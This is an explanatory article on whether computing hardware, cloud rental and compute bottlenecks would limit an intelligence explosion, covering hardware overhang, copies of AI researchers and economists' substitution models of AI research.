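# Hardware and cloud computing as a precondition for an intelligence explosion

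## What an intelligence explosion would ask of computers

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) that occurs because AI systems do the work of improving AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the first ultraintelligent machine, which Good called "the last invention that man need ever make", could design a better one. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

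The argument is about design and leaves out the computers on which the designs would run, which have limited speed and memory and cost money. Elsewhere, Good wavered on how much hardware the machine would need. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978 at a very high cost, because the human cortex has some 10 billion nerve cells with perhaps a hundred branches each. But he added that electronic parts would work about a million times as fast as a nerve cell, so the cost might be lower. By 1965 he thought it fairly probable that even a million-fold speed advantage would not be enough, and that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once, according to the collection of his remarks at organism.earth.

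### How fast is an explosion?

People who argue about whether hardware could hold back an intelligence explosion do not always mean the same thing by the term. Good himself, in a note to the 1962 essay, described it as scientific progress "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel define an intelligence explosion by how far intelligence rises, not how fast. They call human-level general intelligence 1H and count any rise from there to 100H or 1,000H as an explosion, even if it takes a century. At 1,000H, if the whole gain were in speed of thought, an artificial physicist could go from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. They measure the explosion from when an AI able to understand its own design starts work at an AI laboratory, so the years spent building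 that first system do not count.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define an explosion much more strictly, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Suppose, for example, that capability doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The times add up to two years, so capability would pass every finite level within that time. The definition describes a shape of growth in a model, which no physical machine could follow to its end.

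Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for something weaker than an explosion, in which AI systems alone are enough to speed up progress while every outside input, such as human labour and training hardware, stays constant. If doubling times shortened for a while and then levelled off, progress would count as a self-sustaining acceleration only while they were shortening, and never as an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues also point out a gap in Good's reasoning. Even if a machine designs better machines, progress may still fade, either because each improvement is harder to find than the last or because the loop runs short of something it needs.

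Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is closer to ordinary usage in defining an explosion as what happens if the feedback loop makes AI progress very fast. This is the useful definition for a question about hardware, because the answer depends partly on how fast an explosion has to be. A century would leave time to build many generations of chip factories, so the computers that existed at the start would hardly matter. An explosion that took months could use only the computers already installed, plus whatever existing factories produced in the meantime.

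### The quantities that matter

In this field, "compute" means computing power. Its basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures the total number of operations, and FLOP/s measures how many are done per second. The US Department of Energy estimates that a person with pen and paper can do about one operation per second, and a modern personal computer about 150 billion.

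A common yardstick for AI computing power is the H100, a processor from the American firm Nvidia. It performs about 10^15 operations a second (FLOP/s) in the low-precision arithmetic that AI work uses. Nvidia lists twice that rate, 1,979 trillion, by assuming a shortcut for skipping zeros. A person doing one operation a second with a pen would need some 31 million years to match one second of the chip's ordinary output. Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, has put the world's AI computing power at around 20 million of them.

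A chip can only do arithmetic on numbers it can reach. Working memory holds what a computer is using at the moment and loses it when the power fails. Long-term storage, on disks or flash drives, keeps data for years but delivers it far more slowly. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of working memory, enough for 40 billion numbers at two bytes each, while a one-terabyte drive, an ordinary size in a laptop, stores about twelve times as much. An AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights, and a model that has to answer quickly needs all of them in working memory. If they don't fit on one chip, they have to be split across several. According to MEGWARE's *NVIDIA DGX H100 Datasheet*, one standard server, the DGX H100, has eight of these chips with a total of 640 gigabytes of working memory.

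Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. The H100 can move 3.35 terabytes a second, enough to read its whole memory about 42 times. A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, and in the simplest arrangement the chip reads every weight for each piece. A model that fills the memory can therefore write at most about 42 pieces a second for a single user, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Serving many users at once raises the total output, because they share each reading. The H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so a program that does fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle some of the time. Memory bandwidth often limits scientific programs too, according to IEEE's *Exascale Computing*.

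Data move even more slowly between chips. An H100 can read the 80 gigabytes that fill its own memory in 0.02 seconds. Sending them over the direct link to another H100 in the same server takes about 0.2 seconds, and sending them to another server through one 400-gigabit network card takes 1.6 seconds. A fast home internet connection, at one gigabit a second, would take more than ten minutes.

A cluster is a set of computers networked together to run one job or one batch of jobs. In a cluster of 10,000 H100s, or 1,250 of the eight-chip servers, the chips alone would draw up to 7 megawatts. That is roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use, based on the household average in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). How well a job runs on a cluster depends on how much data its parts must exchange. Programmers call a job embarrassingly parallel when it splits into pieces that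 need not communicate while they run, and a slow network has little effect on such a job. Training one large model usually depends more on the network, because the chips exchange results at every step.

People can use a computing cluster without owning one by renting computers over the internet by the hour or the second. Mell and Grance, in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, the standard definition from the US standards agency, describe cloud computing as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources, which a provider can supply and take back with little effort. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for a chip with the H100's peak speed. At those prices, ten thousand chips for 90 days would cost between $32 million and $65 million. If they ran at a quarter of their peak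 speed, which is within Denain and Wu's assumed range for training, they would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Renting hardware is normal even for leading AI developers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

### Training, inference and experiments

AI developers use compute for training, inference and experiments. Training creates a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model, for customers or the developer's own staff. Experiments test research ideas, often by training smaller models and comparing the results.

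Experiments can be the largest computing expense, though they get the least attention. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that only about a tenth of it paid for the final training runs of its released models. The rest went on trial runs, basic research, producing artificial training data and similar work. Inference cost OpenAI another $1.8 billion that year, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs took 23% and 12% of the research compute budget. Experiments' share of the computation is probably somewhat smaller than their share of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

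More recent figures come from Anthropic, which spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

An intelligence explosion would need all three kinds of compute. Running AI systems that do research takes inference compute, testing their ideas takes experiment compute, and turning the successful ideas into a new model takes training compute. Cunningham and colleagues list each as a separate possible bottleneck. They found no public data on how much inference compute developers already use for their own research. This gap matters because that amount would grow if AI systems took over the research.

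A developer can shift chips from one use to another, up to a point. Anthropic runs all its workloads on a single pool of compute. But on the 2026 figures, cutting off every customer and free user would have raised its compute budget for research and training by about half at most.

### Four questions about hardware

The question "Is there enough hardware for an intelligence explosion?" combines four questions, and an answer to one can easily be mistaken for an answer to all of them.

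Running even one human-level system requires a machine with enough arithmetic speed, memory and bandwidth to do what a human mind does at a tolerable pace. Good's calculation based on nerve cells was an early attempt to determine whether a machine could do this. Loosemore and Goertzel distinguish two possibilities, that the first such system will need a world-class supercomputer or that it will need much less.

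One artificial researcher as good as a human would add only one worker to a large profession. Copying would change the scale, because a duplicate of a trained system needs no further training. The number of copies that can run is the stock of suitable hardware divided by the amount each copy uses. On a stock of 20 million H100s, a system that needs ten of them could run in two million copies, while one that needs a million could run in only twenty. Loosemore and Goertzel guess that a massive effort might produce hundreds of world-class supercomputers within a couple of years, but not a million. In the opposite case, called hardware overhang, far more hardware than one copy needs already exists when the software for human-level AI arrives, so a large population of copies can start work at once. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026, the capacity to run AI agents, systems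 that carry out long tasks on their own, rose 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold.

If research can speed up enough while the hardware stays the same, the result is a software intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms alone. Progress in algorithms can be measured by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took 700 times less training compute in 2026 than in 2019. However, developers were also adding hardware rapidly over those years, and no one has yet observed what happens to such progress when the number of researchers grows while the number of chips stays fixed.

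Forethought distinguishes two ways that hardware could grow during an intelligence explosion. AI could design better chips, which existing factories would need many months to adopt and manufacture. Or AI and robots could build more factories, which currently takes years. Training a new leading model takes about three months, so software would probably go through several rounds of improvement before the first AI-designed chips were available in large numbers.

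The answers can differ. Even if a human-level system could run on a single server, and millions of copies ran at once, research could still be slow because all of them would be waiting for the same chips to test their ideas. If the first system took up a whole supercomputer, an explosion could not start suddenly, but it could still happen later, once hardware had become cheaper.

Loosemore and Goertzel hold one of the two main views in the dispute, that hardware will not stop an intelligence explosion. In this view, an expensive first system would delay the explosion, but cheaper computers and better designs would then remove the obstacle. The other view is that computing power is the limit, because AI research consists largely of experiments that need chips, and extra researchers, human or artificial, cannot make up for a shortage of chips. The two sides disagree about how much arithmetic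 and memory a human-level system needs, and about how much the long run of doublings in computing power can show. They also draw different lessons from what people have done with rented cloud clusters and record-breaking machines. They disagree most sharply over whether AI research can speed up on a fixed stock of hardware and, if it cannot, how quickly the stock can grow.

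## The case that hardware will not stop it

In January 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg asked an email list what most limits how fast intelligence can amplify itself. He had recently attended a workshop where some people expected machines to improve so fast that one would leave the rest behind, while others expected improvement slow enough for several to keep pace. Sandberg suggested seven possible limits: the rate of economic growth, the availability of investment, gathering information through experiments, the complexity of software, the hardware needed compared with the hardware available, bandwidth, and light-speed delays.

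Sandberg left the question open. Loosemore and Goertzel treated his list as objections and answered them one at a time. They thought money would not be a problem, because governments and companies that saw a working human-level AI would invest in it whatever the state of the economy. They also thought bandwidth and light-speed delay were unlikely to matter early on, because the brain's own signals are so slow. But they accepted that a hardware shortage could slow the explosion down.

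### Copies and their cost

The argument assumes there is already an AI good enough at AI research to understand and improve its own design. Every human generation has to educate its scientists from scratch, but copying an AI that had become a world expert in some field would produce a community of experts who could work together. Loosemore and Goertzel consider such copying one of the main mechanisms of an intelligence explosion, so for them hardware matters mostly because it determines the number of copies.

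If the first system needs only modest hardware, the explosion starts at full speed. If it needs a world-class supercomputer, copying will be slow, which would damp the early stage of the explosion. One guess is that a couple of years would yield hundreds of such machines at most. But as hardware became cheaper, the same money would run more copies. Those copies would work on better AI designs and faster computers, which would make the next copies cheaper still, and the explosion would pick up speed again.

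In Loosemore and Goertzel's two examples, an intelligence explosion happens, but at very different speeds. An AI that needed an expensive, unusual supercomputer and had owners who moved slowly might take five years to double its intelligence. One built from open-source software on ordinary machines might take two months, because its owners could achieve most of the doubling by adding machines.

Peter Bishop, a futurist, questioned the starting point of Loosemore and Goertzel's essay in a commentary written for its published version in 2012. People do not understand how their own minds work, he argued, and they might build an AI, perhaps a large neural network, without understanding that either. The AI might then know no more about its design than they did. Today's leading models are neural networks that their developers understand poorly, but developers have kept improving them by changing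 the training method, testing the result and keeping what works. An AI could do the same, which would make hardware more important because the tests need chips.

AI companies already routinely load the same model onto thousands of chips to serve their customers, but how much a thousand copies would achieve together is less clear. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues for a fast explosion but doubts that human research speeds up much when more people join it. He cites a 1999 chess game played over the internet, in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves. (Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the example.) Copies of an AI should combine better than people do, because the best player on such a team could pass its skill directly to all the others. But some discoveries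 have to wait for earlier ones, and extra workers cannot shorten that wait. Yudkowsky notes that Intel did not hire twice as many researchers to bring out new generations of chips twice as fast.

If recent trends continued, the damped stage would last a few years before falling compute requirements restored the feedback, even without any help from the copies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the compute available for inference grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends allow 25 times as many copies each year. At that rate, the world could go from running twenty copies of the system that needs a million H100s to running 500 after one year, 12,500 after two and more than 300,000 after three. These are upper estimates, because they assume that all the progress goes into running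 more copies. A developer might prefer to run fewer but smarter models, or to let each one think for longer.

Costs do not fall by themselves either. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, the chip industry kept up its regular doublings between 1971 and 2014 only by putting enormously more money and labour into research. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, some of the new artificial researchers would be needed just to keep costs falling at the old rate. A reader in the online discussion *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* argued that chip design includes problems that get much harder as chips grow, so each generation of computers may help less in designing the next. These objections are compatible with Loosemore and Goertzel's delay but cast doubt on the acceleration supposed to follow it.

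### Thinking faster and thinking better

In their second argument, Loosemore and Goertzel distinguish two ways an AI could improve. It could think faster by running the same program on faster hardware, or think better by using a program with more powerful methods. They call the second an increase in "depth of thought", and they expect it to be harder and perhaps subject to limits that nobody yet understands. If the AI's software proved too complex to improve, the AI could develop faster hardware instead. They consider a thousandfold speedup a conservative estimate for moving a brain-like design from nerve cells to electronics. Such a speedup might bring a thousand years of science in one year, if experiments kept up.

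In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter imagined a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If the computer running them becomes faster, the minds and their world speed up together, so they notice no change. They have the same thoughts in the same order, and a discovery takes them as many of their own years as before. Only people outside the simulation see the speedup. Hutter concluded that such a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

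A thousand years of research in one year would still be a drastic change for anyone outside, so Hutter's distinction does not defeat the fallback. The fallback has a more serious problem if the minds speed up but their experiments do not. A researcher who thought a thousand times as fast as a human would experience a one-day experiment as a wait of almost three years. Yudkowsky writes that astronomers who thought twice as fast would only become twice as frustrated about telescope time. As a rough test of what holds a field back, he suggests looking at whether its equipment sits idle. A laboratory that closes at night must be short of researcher time, while observatories schedule every minute of their telescopes, which suggests they are short of telescope time.

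Loosemore and Goertzel reply that companies complain about the cost and scarcity of good scientists, not that nature is too slow. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if research had reached the limits of both at once. But a laboratory that divides its budget sensibly will end up short of both people and equipment, because it will hire until one more person adds less than the same money spent on equipment. By Yudkowsky's test, AI research looks more like astronomy, because the chips keep running when the staff go home.

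The fallback also assumes that faster hardware will be available, which has become less plausible. Yudkowsky observed in 2013 that Intel's new factories had hardly increased the speed at which chips carry out sequential steps since 2004. Computers had improved mostly by doing more things at the same time. He therefore gave up his earlier belief that faster chips would drive an intelligence explosion. He expected an AI to improve its algorithms and spread onto existing machines, since waiting for new chips would take too long.

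Present-day language models are not a thousand times faster than people either. A model that fills the memory of an H100 chip can write at most about 42 pieces of text a second for one user. A commenter on *we are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, an online essay about spare computing power, put the speed of human thought at roughly nine pieces a second. On those figures the model is about five times as fast, although splitting it across several chips can raise its speed.

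### Hardware overhang

Loosemore and Goertzel do not say whether the first human-level system is more likely to need a supercomputer or something much smaller. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) had already connected that question to when the software arrives. They began with an argument from the roboticist Hans Moravec and others that computers as powerful as the brain would become cheap within a few decades and the necessary software would follow within about twenty years, so human-level AI would arrive before 2060.

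Critics had attacked the second step because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program it. Sandberg took this criticism seriously in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his summary of the work with Shulman. He noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. The missing ideas seemed to be rare and to depend on one another, so 10,000 people working for one year would probably not achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

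However, slow progress in software would make the explosion sharper. If the software is easy to write, human-level AI will arrive as soon as the biggest machine a project can afford is able to run it. Little hardware will be left for copies, so at the start the explosion can grow only as fast as the hardware does. If the software is hard to write, chips will keep improving while the programmers are stuck. When they succeed, there will be a hardware overhang, meaning enough spare hardware to run many copies from the start. People who are pessimistic about software should therefore expect the explosion to come later but more suddenly than optimists do. Sandberg found it hard to see how anyone could coherently argue for one that was both late and smooth.

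A small example shows how strongly the delay matters. Suppose that the hardware a project can afford doubles every *D* years, and that today it is just enough to run one human-level system. If the software arrives *T* years from now, and one copy still needs the same amount of hardware, the project can run

$$N = 2^{T/D}$$

copies on the first day. With a doubling time of two years, a delay of ten years gives 32 copies and a delay of twenty years gives 1,024. Had the software been ready today, the project would have started with one copy, and ordinary hardware growth would have taken the same twenty years to bring it to 1,024. Both projects end up with the same number of copies on the same date. But in the late case the first 1,024 artificial researchers appear together, and in the early case the world has had twenty years to get used to them.

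The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If hardware doubled every year, a ten-year delay would be enough for 1,024 copies. Epoch AI estimates that world AI computing capacity has recently grown faster still, by a factor of 2.6 a year. At that rate, a five-year delay would multiply the number of copies by about 120.

Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, add that if the owners have to pay for the computing, the population of AIs will grow until one more copy earns less than it costs to run. Muehlhauser and Salamon make a similar argument in a longer 2012 survey, using the term "computing overhang", and point out that the AIs could soon outnumber humans.

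Chess provides some evidence that hardware can run far ahead of software. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion. But according to hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern chess program Stockfish could reach the same playing strength on an ordinary personal computer from 1994, when nobody knew how to write such a program. The example is weaker evidence about today's AI, because hippke also found that chess programs built on neural networks lose more of their strength on slow machines. Chess programs also improved gradually over those years, which shows that unused hardware capacity, or overhang, can exist without a software discovery that uses it up in one jump.

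Jumps of that kind seem to be rare in other fields. Heninger (2023), in *are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, looked for technologies in which progress stopped for a while and then caught up. Land speed records partly caught up, but the gain did not last, and Heninger concluded that overhang is uncommon. A reader objected that such halts are themselves rare, so there have been few chances to observe a jump after one. AI also differs from a racing car because its main component, the chip, has many other buyers and keeps improving when AI research stalls. Shulman and Sandberg's argument depends on that difference, so Heninger's cases do not test it well.

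AI had something like an overhang around 2020, though more of money than of chips. *Are we in an AI overhang?* noted that the compute to train the language model GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million, a trivial sum for a company like Google. Its author expected projects a hundred times as large to follow within months. Developers did scale up, but over years, and by 2024 OpenAI alone was spending a thousand times GPT-3's estimated training cost each year on compute for research and development.

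### The machines are already in use

The main objection to the overhang argument comes from that growth in spending. Leading laboratories now train their models on the largest clusters they can get. In Sandberg's terms, this is the hardware-limited case, in which the first human-level system arrives near the limit of what anyone can afford and has little spare hardware to spread onto. *Hardware overhang*, a short reference page from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, describes the same alternative, in which the first powerful AI is very expensive and therefore stays rare.

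Plenty of evidence shows that the chips are in heavy use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes compute as a leading laboratory's main input, which the laboratory must divide among research, safety work and customers. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that in late March 2026 some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude models were using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, after Anthropic tightened its limits at peak times.

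Some people have used this objection as a reason to hurry. They argue that if developers always use most of the world's computing power for the smartest AI they can build, no large reserve of hardware can accumulate, and change will be gradual. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar argument in 2023, according to *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The supplement rejects the argument and adds that Altman later rushed to build far more hardware.

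The usual reply is that running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog guesses that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, needed about 10,000 chips to train but could run on about eight. The gap widens as models grow. A model with three times as many weights needs about three times the compute to run but about nine times the compute to train, because training it well also takes about three times as much data. When training ends, the cluster is free to run the model, and *we are headed into an extreme compute overhang* estimates that one such cluster could run more than a million copies of the model it trained.

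Sandberg's two cases assumed that creating the first human-level AI would take about as much hardware as running it, but modern AI systems take far more hardware to train than to run. Even if the size of the largest cluster limits how early a system can be trained, that cluster can run a great many copies as soon as training ends. This is a good answer to the claim that the first human-level AI must be rare. It fails only if the model is so large that running one copy would fill most of its training cluster.

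The overhang argument is a weaker answer to the claim that the hardware is already in use. A developer that has just finished one model wants the cluster for experiments and for training the next. Defenders of the argument can reply that it doesn't require idle chips. AI Impacts defines overhang by the hardware that people could divert to powerful AI, and in Salamon and Bostrom's account, the copies would displace any use of computing worth less than their own work. An AI that did research as well as a human expert would probably displace many such uses. But a single company can gain only so much compute this way. At Anthropic, turning away every customer would have increased the compute for research and training by only about half. A larger gain would have to come from other companies' chips, and their owners would want to run AIs too.

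The new copies would also replace older ones. Before a human-level model is finished, its developer's chips are already running many copies of a slightly weaker model, some of which help with research. The number of artificial workers therefore might not increase when the new model is ready. If only their ability changes, a sudden explosion requires a threshold at which a small gain in ability makes a large difference to what the copies can do. The If Anyone Builds It supplement argues that such thresholds are likely. The change from chimpanzee to human intelligence was gradual from generation to generation but quick by the standards of evolution, and its consequences were enormous. One example from biology cannot show that AI research has such a threshold, or where it lies.

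Recent defenders of the view rely less on spare hardware and more on a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that sceptics tend to ask whether AI could build better chips quickly enough, although AI could improve software without waiting for new factories. Yudkowsky argued similarly from evolution that a large gain in intelligence did not require an exponential increase in hardware, since the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He was unsure how much to rely on the comparison, partly because the difficulty of childbirth may have kept human heads small. He also thought that an AI that started out slow on a huge amount of hardware might gain the most from better algorithms, since each improvement would apply to all of that hardware.

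AI seems to have a lot of room to become more efficient. A human runs on about as much power as a large light bulb, while a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city. The comparison shows that physics allows far more efficient intelligence than today's AI, but not how many experiments it would take to find the designs, or how many chips those experiments would use.

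## The case that computing power is the limit

People who think computing power is the limit point out that researchers can rarely work out on paper whether a new way of training an AI system will beat the old one. Most ideas fail, so each success takes many trials, and every trial uses chips.

Suppose an AI company replaced a few thousand human researchers with millions of artificial ones but bought no new chips. At first the AI researchers would use the existing chips better. They could design more informative experiments, remove wasteful code and stop failing runs early. Once those savings ran out, most of the extra researchers would be waiting for machines. Tom Davidson sets out this argument, in order to answer it, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He explains that its supporters doubt the company could even sustain its new,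 higher speed. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each new improvement takes more experiments than the last, and progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that automation will far outweigh the growing difficulty of research, but only for the part that consists of thinking. Artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data.

The history of software offers some evidence that computing power is the limit. According to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest progress in algorithms of any software field, each at about three to four times a year. An earlier Epoch AI article, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, suggests that this is because better hardware lets people explore more complex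 algorithms. The two could also have grown together because a field that attracts money can both buy chips and hire researchers. Epoch AI accepts that the correlation alone cannot show how much researchers need the chips.

Epoch AI also points out that software libraries and AI coding tools had automated much of the programming in research without any dramatic acceleration. It made this observation before AI wrote most of the code at leading companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still judged the feedback from AI to AI research too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it was getting stronger.

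The companies would also have to let artificial researchers use the chips. In a discussion on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, one side doubts that laboratories so short of compute would give these researchers unrestricted use of billions of dollars' worth of it. The other side answers that researchers who made rapid progress would soon save more compute than they had used. This answer works only if their experiments produce results quickly, which is the point in dispute.

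### Gains that grow with the machines

Past progress in algorithms may have depended on growing compute. An earlier study estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They took a small modern language model, replaced its components with older versions and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, all the changes they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as the standard design of the early 2010s.

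That older design was the LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time. The Transformer, introduced in 2017 and used in today's language models, can process all the words of a passage at once. Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing progress when they compared the two designs at several sizes. The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one, which takes a larger training run. They extended the trend to the typical large training run of 2023 and estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early form of Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

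Another change also mattered more as models grew. Developers had followed a rule that put too much of any extra compute into larger models and too little into more training text. Correcting the balance cut the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, the two changes make up 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. A developer who had stayed at a very small scale would have gained only about a factor of 20 from better algorithms over the period, less than the gain from a decade of improvement in chips.

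If this is right, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady series of inventions came from using two inventions on ever larger machines. The gains from those two would stop growing on fixed hardware. Researchers could still find new inventions that help at the scale already reached, but more slowly than the historical rate of progress suggests.

The estimate extrapolates from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 FLOP to training runs about 100,000 times as large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds the result suggestive but shaky for this reason. It attributes much of the measured progress to better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test experimentally. Models had recently improved a good deal without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than scale does.

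### A formula for waiting

Economists have a standard formula for how two inputs combine when one cannot fully replace the other. Applied to AI research, it reads

$$Y = \left[aK^{r} + (1-a)L^{r}\right]^{1/r}$$

where *Y* is the pace of progress in algorithms, *K* is compute and *L* is research labour, human or artificial. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour at the start. The number *r* sets how easily one can stand in for the other. If today's amounts of compute and labour both count as 1, today's pace is also 1.

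Now keep compute at *K* = 1 and add researchers. Since 1 to any power is 1, the formula becomes

$$Y = \left[a + (1-a)L^{r}\right]^{1/r}$$

When *r* is negative, *L^r* shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. The sum in the brackets falls towards *a* but always stays above it. The outer exponent, 1/*r*, is negative too, so a smaller sum means a larger *Y*. The pace therefore rises towards

$$Y_{\max} = a^{1/r}$$

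and can never exceed it, however many researchers there are.

When *r* = −1 and *a* = 0.5, research is like a year-long project with six months of thinking followed by six months of experiments. Infinitely many researchers could cut the thinking time to zero, but the experiments would still take six months, so research could go at most twice as fast. When *r* is closer to zero, good thinking can replace some of the experiments.

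The table gives the pace of progress as a multiple of today's, with compute fixed and *a* = 0.5.

| *r* | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | about 1,000 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

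Economists usually measure *r* through the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − *r*). If chips become 1% cheaper relative to wages and firms respond by using 0.7% more chips per worker, the elasticity is 0.7. The two inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. A fixed supply of one input puts a ceiling on output only if they are complements.

The ceilings also depend on *a*. At *r* = −0.4, the ceiling is about 20 if *a* is 0.3 but only 2.4 if *a* is 0.7. If a company divides its research budget sensibly and spends more on compute than on people, its *a* would be above one half, and its ceiling would be lower than the table shows.

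### Evidence from factories

Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it looked at other industries. One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity between labour and capital, such as machines and buildings, at 0.7. That makes *r* about −0.4, which Davidson calculates would limit progress to about six times today's pace. Epoch AI concluded that complementarity of this strength would end a software explosion before algorithms became ten times as efficient.

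Davidson could not tell where the tenfold figure came from, but an explosion can fade well before research reaches its maximum speed. At *r* = −0.4, adding 1% more researchers speeds up research by 0.5% at the start. With ten times as many researchers, another 1% adds only 0.28%, and with a hundred times as many, it adds 0.14%. Each discovery also makes the next one harder. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency allows 1% more artificial researchers to run but makes further gains 0.3% harder to find. Growth then accelerates at first, because 0.5 is more than 0.3, but begins to slow once algorithms are about eight times as efficient.

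The same problem can arise elsewhere in the loop. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the feedback from AI capabilities by multiplying the responses at each step, from better algorithms to more capable AI and from more capable AI to new discoveries. A weak response at one step, such as one caused by a shortage of chips for running AI researchers, therefore weakens the whole loop.

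Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive a stricter result. They define an explosion as growth in algorithm quality that accelerates without limit. With an elasticity below 1 and fixed hardware, this can happen only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. But in that case a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Their result still allows a large but temporary acceleration, which might matter a great deal.

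### Davidson's replies

Davidson doubts that factory data are a good guide to AI research. Economists' estimates of *r* range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum speed anywhere from 2 to 100 times today's. These estimates typically come from cases where labour per unit of capital varied only about twofold. In a software intelligence explosion, research labour per chip would grow by factors of thousands or more, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

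This uncertainty could favour either side, since the true ceiling might be lower than the formula predicts. But recent history is hard to reconcile with *r* = −0.4. The formula treats its two inputs alike, so it also implies that extra compute can multiply the output of a fixed number of researchers by at most about six. The compute used to train notable AI models has grown about fourfold a year, or more than a millionfold in a decade, while research staffs have grown far less. If *r* were −0.4, additional chips should by now be almost useless to researchers, yet laboratories still want as many as they can get.

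Davidson also argues that inputs replace each other more easily when people have time to reorganise. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce may have nothing for the new workers to do until it finds methods that suit them. Over long periods the economy behaves roughly as if *r* were zero, and Davidson follows the economist Charles Jones in explaining that people eventually invent such methods. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research in days or weeks. In principle they could even do an experiment's arithmetic mentally, without separate chips. Davidson does not think this would be practical, and the AIs run on chips themselves, so they would use far more compute than they saved.

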